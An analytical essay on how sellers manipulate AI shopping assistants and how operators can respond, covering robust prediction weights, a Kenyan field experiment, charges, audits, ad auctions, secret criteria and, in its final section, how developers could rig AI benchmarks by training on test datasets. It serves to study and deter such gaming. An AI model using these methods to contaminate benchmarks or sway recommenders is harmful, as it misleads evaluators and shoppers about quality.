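Suppose an assistant estimates a kettle's quality from its customer ratings. When all the ratings are genuine, an extra point of rating means an extra point of quality on average, so the assistant gives ratings a weight of 1. Sellers then buy fake reviews, some more skilfully than others, and ratings become a worse guide to quality. The operator gathers new data and lowers the weight, so sellers buy fewer fakes. The weight may eventually settle at a value that fits the ratings produced when sellers respond to it.

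Frankel and Kartik prove that the operator does better to commit to a lower weight than that. In their example, quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally among sellers. If the assistant uses a weight of β, its average squared error, as a fraction of the variation in quality, is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from paying too little attention to real differences, and the second is the error that manipulation adds.

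| Weight on ratings (β) | Error | Spending on manipulation, relative to β = 1 | Weight that would fit the resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before allowing for manipulation) | 1.00 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.68 (where retraining settles) | 0.32 | 47% | 0.68 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.29 | 35% | 0.74 |
| 0 (ignore ratings) | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.68 already fits the data, so lowering it slightly does almost no direct harm, and it leads every seller to buy fewer fake reviews. If each extra point of rating costs a seller more than the last, lowering the weight to 0.59 cuts the error by 9% and spending on manipulation by a quarter. Frankel and Kartik's operator cares only about accuracy, and an operator that also counted the sellers' costs would choose an even lower weight.

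This commitment is hard to keep. Once sellers have adapted to a weight of 0.59, the data justify 0.74, and if sellers expect the operator to switch, they will keep buying reviews. Competition makes the commitment harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to other banks, and the same would apply to rival assistants reading the same ratings. They suggest that a government might have to intervene in such a market.

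If buying reviews is strongly linked to making worse kettles and manipulation is modest, the best weight can be above 1, because fake reviews narrow the visible gap between good and bad kettles. It is still below the weight that retraining settles on.

### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a version of this idea with real money. They built a smartphone app that recorded how about 1,500 Kenyans used their phones and paid them each week. In some weeks the pay did not depend on behaviour. In others the app paid for a single action, such as sending texts, which showed how readily people would change it. In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use looked like that of a target group, such as high earners. Some participants saw the scoring formula, and others knew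 only the target.

In their model, shifting a behaviour by d units costs a person cd²/2, so someone who earns b per unit shifts it by b/c. They estimated c at 0.035 cents for texts sent and 0.48 cents for calls made. A standard formula for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents per text and added 0.625 cents per call. By these estimates, a person who knew the formula would send 11 fewer texts a week but make only 1.3 more calls.

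The manipulation-robust formula minimizes the error that remains after people have made such shifts. It deducted only 0.107 cents per text sent and kept most of the weight on calls. Averaged over all the targets, the typical errors in what the app paid were:

| Formula | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

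Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. An operator that switched to the robust formula and published it would see an increase of only 9.3%. The difference between the two published formulas was statistically significant across all targets, but not for income alone. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in income.

Two simpler remedies did worse in the team's simulations. Dropping every easily manipulated behaviour threw away useful information, since some of the most predictive features, such as the phone's average battery level, were easy to change. Repeatedly retraining the standard formula nearly matched the robust one after about four rounds, but performance then got worse, and for one target it ended up below where it had started.

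Participants did not compete with one another, and the researchers measured errors rather than effort, so the experiment doesn't show how much a robust formula would save in a contest. The Tullock formula gives an estimate of the saving. If each doubling of effort adds the same number of points to the manipulable part of a score, halving the weight on that part halves the sensitivity r. With five sellers, a $100 prize and an initial r of 1, total spending falls from $80 to $40.

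### Obstacles and charges

An operator can make manipulation harder or more expensive. An *obstacle*, such as a rule that only verified buyers may post reviews, makes each fake review take more work. A *charge* is a fee or fine that the manipulator pays to someone else.

Let each unit of manipulation use up c dollars of labour and computing, and let the seller also pay a charge of τ. As before, a seller's total outlay in a Tullock contest does not depend on what each unit costs it:

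(c + τ)x = r(n−1)V / n²

But a fraction τ/(c + τ) of that outlay is now a transfer. Suppose a rewrite of a product page takes $1 of work, and compare an obstacle with a charge that makes rewrites equally expensive:

| Five sellers, r = 1, prize of $100 | Rewrites by each | Labour and computing, all sellers | Charges, all sellers | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 16 | $80 | $0 | $4 |
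| Obstacle: a rewrite takes $4 of work | 4 | $80 | $0 | $4 |
| Charge: $1 of work plus a $3 fee | 4 | $20 | $60 | $4 |

Both measures cut the volume of manipulation by three quarters, which helps shoppers if manipulated pages mislead the assistant. Only the charge reduces wasted resources, and it does so without lowering the sellers' profits. In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) study taxes on contestants' spending and profits, and similarly identify conditions under which a tax raises money without reducing firms' profits.

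Obstacles work better under the softmax rule with rising costs. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, sellers do 3.2 units of work each and spend $25.60 in total. An obstacle that doubles the cost of any given amount of work halves both the work and the spending. A charge of $1.60 per unit also halves the work, but it cuts the resources used to $6.40, and sellers pay another $12.80 to whoever collects the charge.

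If the operator keeps the money, it has a reason to keep competition intense. In the Tullock example, its income rises in proportion to r, so it would gain by making its assistant easier to sway. Paying the money to a public body instead would remove that motive.

To charge for manipulation, the operator also has to count it. It can bill for each page or update, but this discourages useful updates too. A commission on recommended sales requires no such count. If the operator takes 75% of the $100, sellers compete for the remaining $25 and spend $20 in total, the same waste as with the $3 fee. But each seller's profit falls from $4 to $1, and a seller who makes a better kettle earns only a quarter as much from the improvement.

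### When sellers can switch to improvement

So far sellers have had only one way to raise their scores. Suppose a $2 unit of improvement raises a seller's chances as much as a $1 rewrite. Sellers will buy whichever is cheaper, and total spending in the Tullock contest will stay at $80.

| Measure | Resources spent on manipulation | Charges | Resources spent on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $0 | $0 |
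| Obstacle: a rewrite takes $1.90 of work | $80 | $0 | $0 |
| Charge of $0.90 per rewrite | $42 | $38 | $0 |
| Either one, if it takes a rewrite above $2 | $0 | $0 | $80 |

An obstacle is now useless until it makes manipulation cost more than improvement, at which point sellers shift all their spending to improvement. As the charge rises toward that point, it turns more of the spending into a transfer, but never more than half, because sellers stop manipulating once a rewrite costs $2. The $3 fee from the previous example would collect nothing.

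Redirecting the spending isn't automatically a gain. If shoppers buy only the recommended kettle, just $16 of the $80 goes into a kettle that somebody uses, so each of those dollars must be worth $5 to the shopper to cover the full $80. Redirecting the spending does better than the $0.90 charge, which still wastes $42, if each of those dollars is worth more than about $2.40.

Real sellers would move some of their effort earlier, since the easiest improvements cost little, and some kinds of effort reinforce each other. Researchers disagree about whether adding a second kind of effort raises or lowers total spending. Hausken (2016) finds that it lowers spending because contestants can divide their effort more cost-effectively, but reports that Arbatskaya and Mialon found the opposite in evenly matched contests.

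### Audits and penalties

An audit with a fine is a charge that only some manipulators pay. If an operator audits a tenth of sellers and fines them $30 per manipulative rewrite, the expected charge is $3, the same as the fee above. But each audit takes $20 of work, which adds an average of $10 per contest. The total waste is therefore $30, compared with $20 under a simple fee, but still much less than $80.

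The fine has to rise with the amount of manipulation. Suppose instead that the expected penalty is a flat $10 for any amount, and that a seller who does not manipulate cannot win. The penalty then works like an entry fee. Two of the five sellers drop out, but the other three still spend a total of $66.67 competing with one another.

Auditors also make mistakes. Return to the two sellers who could each spend $30 on tuning their pages, which raised a seller's profit by $20 whatever its rival did. Let an audit flag a manipulator with probability d and an honest seller with probability e, and let every flagged seller pay a fine F. Honesty pays if

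(d − e) × F > $20

| Manipulators flagged | Honest sellers flagged | Fine needed | Average cost to an honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | $33.33 | $0 |
| 60% | 10% | $40 | $4 |
| 20% | 10% | $200 | $20 |

If both sellers are honest, each earns $50 before fines, so the inaccurate audit in the last row takes 40% of each seller's earnings. The fines are transfers, but appeals use up resources. Honest sellers might also avoid useful edits, such as adding a measured boiling time, for fear that an auditor will mistake them for manipulation.

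When manipulators are rare, even a fairly good audit flags mostly innocent sellers. If 50 of 1,000 sellers manipulate, the audit in the middle row flags 30 of them and 95 honest sellers.

Contestants can also frame their rivals. If an operator penalizes any kettle with fake reviews, a seller can buy fake reviews for a rival's kettle. Hausken describes a model by Kai Konrad in which contestants can sabotage one another as well as promote themselves, which may increase total spending.

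Large fines would let an operator audit rarely, but a seller can't pay more than it has. With the audit in the middle row, manipulating raises the expected fine for a seller with $30 in assets by only $15, which is less than the $20 it stands to gain, so it manipulates. Deterring it would require the probabilities of a fine in the two cases, manipulating and being honest, to differ by more than two thirds. No audit can deter a shell company with $15, because the most it can lose is less than the $20 gain. The cap also weakens fines that rise with each offence. At $30 per rewrite, a seller with $90 has nothing more to lose after its third.

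An operator could demand a deposit before listing a seller, and keep it if an audit finds manipulation. This restores the threat of a penalty, but shuts out honest sellers who can't afford the deposit. The recommendations an established seller expects in future years already act like a deposit, provided the operator can stop a banned seller from returning under another name.

### Selling places openly

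An operator could instead sell the recommendation. If it is worth $100 to each of five sellers and only the winner pays, the bidding rises to $100, which the operator receives. In an all-pay auction, the same sellers would also spend a combined $100 on average, but on work whose only purpose is to beat the others.

In *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025) design auctions for advertisements inside an AI-written answer. Microsoft and Perplexity had begun to try such advertisements. In the paper's example, an answer about keeping pets healthy mentions one sponsor's advice on pet food and another's grain-free dog food. Each advertiser states what a click is worth to it. The platform estimates how likely readers are to click on each advertisement in each possible place, since an advertisement that suits one sentence may look odd in another. It then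 picks the arrangement with the highest total value of clicks, allowing for the clicks that advertisements take from one another.

An auction can charge each winner the value that the other advertisers lose because it takes part, which makes honest bidding the best strategy for everyone. Suppose advertisers A and B compete for one ad slot. A values a click at $2 and would get one from 10% of readers, while B values a click at $5 but would get one from only 3%. The slot is worth 20 cents per reader to A and 15 cents to B, so A wins and pays 15 cents per reader, or $1.50 per click.

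In the example the higher bidder lost because few readers wanted to click on its advertisement, which helps answer the usual objection that the auction sells rank to the richest. But the auction ignores most of what the shopper gains or loses. Suppose the best kettle would bring its seller $20 of profit and the shopper $60 of benefit, while an overpriced one would bring $50 and $25. If both get equal clicks and equal sales per click, the overpriced kettle wins the auction, leaving the shopper $35 worse off and society $5 worse off than if the best kettle had won. A small firm that can't borrow might also be outbid even when it has more to gain than its rival, though paying only for clicks makes this less likely.

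The operator could correct for this by adding its estimate of the shopper's benefit to each bid. The best kettle would then win by 80 to 75, but sellers would have a reason to manipulate the estimate. Advertisers have the same reason to manipulate a platform's estimate of an advertisement's click rate, because raising the estimate by 10% helps them as much as bidding 10% more.

If the operator sells only some of its recommendations, sellers still compete for the rest. When it sells 30%, five sellers at r = 1 still spend $56 competing for the other 70%, the same as when it shared 30% equally. Selling all of them would end that spending, but the assistant would then be an advertising service, and shoppers would have less reason to follow its advice.

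### Secret and changing criteria

The magazine *U.S. News* ranks American law schools using a formula that it long published in full. Schools responded by cutting their full-time student numbers to raise median test scores and creating make-work jobs for their own graduates. The magazine later said it would be less open about its methods. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, use this case to introduce Jeremy Bentham's 1830 argument that candidates who cannot predict an examination have to study the whole syllabus.

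Ederer and colleagues model a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier. If the worker also knows the pay formula, they concentrate on the easier task. In the opaque scheme, the employer commits to choosing at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task, and the worker acts before learning which one applies.

For example, suppose a kettle seller has $12 to spend. A point on reviews costs $1, a point on low returns costs $1.20, and the assistant will score only one of the two, with each equally likely.

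| How the seller spends $12 | Points if reviews count | Points if returns count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on reviews | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal points on each | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 |

A cautious seller chooses the second row to be safe, but a seller that cares only about the average still puts everything into reviews. Ederer and colleagues find that some transparent scheme is better than any opaque one if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, or if the employer has too little need to have both tasks done. Even when opacity works, the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk.

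An operator gains little by drawing a new criterion for each shopper, because the risk to each seller averages out over thousands of recommendations. To benefit, it has to keep one secret criterion for a long time, which gives sellers time to discover it.

The Kenyan experiment shows that secrecy can work for a while. When participants could see the formula, 75% of the measured changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they couldn't. But each challenge lasted only a week, and a firm can keep testing a ranker for months. People can also learn a rule from third parties, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) note in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study. They found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score".

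Sellers can spend more on discovering secret criteria than the secrecy saves them in the contest. Suppose a seller must spend $8 on tests to learn what the assistant currently rewards, and has no chance of winning otherwise. At r = 1, only three of the five sellers can compete profitably. Together they spend $24 on tests and $66.67 on the contest, for a total of $90.67. If the operator had published the criteria, all five sellers would have competed and spent a total of $80. Sellers must pay for the tests again each time the criteria change, unless they can buy the results from a specialist.

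Publishing the scoring rule may also improve what sellers compete over. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) distinguishes features that cause the outcome the evaluator wants from those that only correlate with it. Durability makes a kettle better, while a polished product page may only be more common among good kettles. If every seller knows that polish counts and adds it, polish no longer separates them, and they have to compete on durability, which is cheaper for the makers of good kettles to provide. The evaluator can gain from this even if publishing doesn't reduce gaming.

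### Several evaluators

Adding evaluators reduces spending only under certain conditions. If two assistants split the same shoppers, each accounts for half the prize, and five sellers at r = 1 still spend $80 in total. If a second leaderboard creates its own $100 prize, because topping it brings in customers the winner would not otherwise have had, the sellers spend $160 in total. Most cases fall between these two, because a model that tops a new leaderboard takes some business from the old leaderboard's winner and also gains some publicity of its own.

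Fixed costs produce a different pattern. In the earlier example with twenty shoppers, finding a quirk in an assistant cost $300 and was worth $50 per shopper to the seller that used it alone. Divide the shoppers equally among separate assistants:

| Assistants | Value of a quirk in each | Spent on finding quirks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $300 |
| 2 | $500 | $600 |
| 3 | $333 | $900 |
| 4 | $250 | $0 |

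In this example, a little competition between assistants triples the waste, while slightly more competition removes it. The assistants must also have different weaknesses, but they may not if all four run on the same underlying model.

An operator can also have several evaluators judge each contestant and combine their verdicts, so a contestant has to sway many of them to win a single prize. AI benchmarks do this when they combine results from dozens of tests.

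### Rigging a benchmark

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat each dataset in a benchmark as a voter, each model as a candidate, and training on a dataset as bribing a voter. For every model on two public leaderboards, they calculated the smallest number of datasets its developer would have to train it on for it to rank first.

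The two benchmarks were MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. The first leaderboard had 22 models and the second had 4,507. The number of datasets needed by the median model depended on how the leaderboard combined the results:

| Models ranked by | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
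| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority (matching or beating each rival on at least half the datasets) | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate against other models | 44.5 | 22 |

Average scores are easy to rig because a few large gains can make up for small deficits elsewhere. If a model trails by an average of 2 points over 57 subjects, its total deficit is 114 points, which its developer can erase by cheating on three subjects where the model has 40 points left to gain. Under the win rate, a perfect score in a subject counts for no more than narrowly beating the best rival, so the developer has to cheat on many more subjects.

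The calculation assumes that training on a dataset produces a perfect score on it and leaves all other scores unchanged. Real leaks may help less and can harm performance on other tasks, so these figures probably understate how hard rigging is. The researchers also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets under the win rate is computationally hard in the worst case, but this offers little protection in practice because standard software solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards.

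Developers of models near the top are more likely to cheat their way to first place than the developer of the median model, because they need far fewer datasets to do it. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place with five datasets or fewer under the average score, compared with 5% under the win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 1.0% and 0.5%.

A scoring rule that requires a developer to train on more datasets to rig the ranking can either prevent waste or add to it. Suppose first place is worth $100 to a developer, whose rivals do not respond. If training on each BIG-Bench Hard dataset costs $5, the median developer would pay $65 to win under the average score but would not pay the $110 needed under the win rate. If each dataset costs $2, rigging is worthwhile under both rules, and using the win rate raises the developer's spending from $26 to $44.

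Gordienko and colleagues note that training on more datasets also makes detection more likely. If an auditor has an independent 5% chance of noticing each dataset, the chance of catching the median developer on MMLU rises from 56% under the average score to 90% under the win rate. An operator that can impose penalties therefore gains more from using the win rate than one that relies on the cost of training alone.

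A drawback of the win rate is that a model's position depends on which other models are on the list. Partly for this reason, HELM, the project behind the MMLU leaderboard in the study, moved from win rates to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Developers might also be able to exploit win rates by entering clones.
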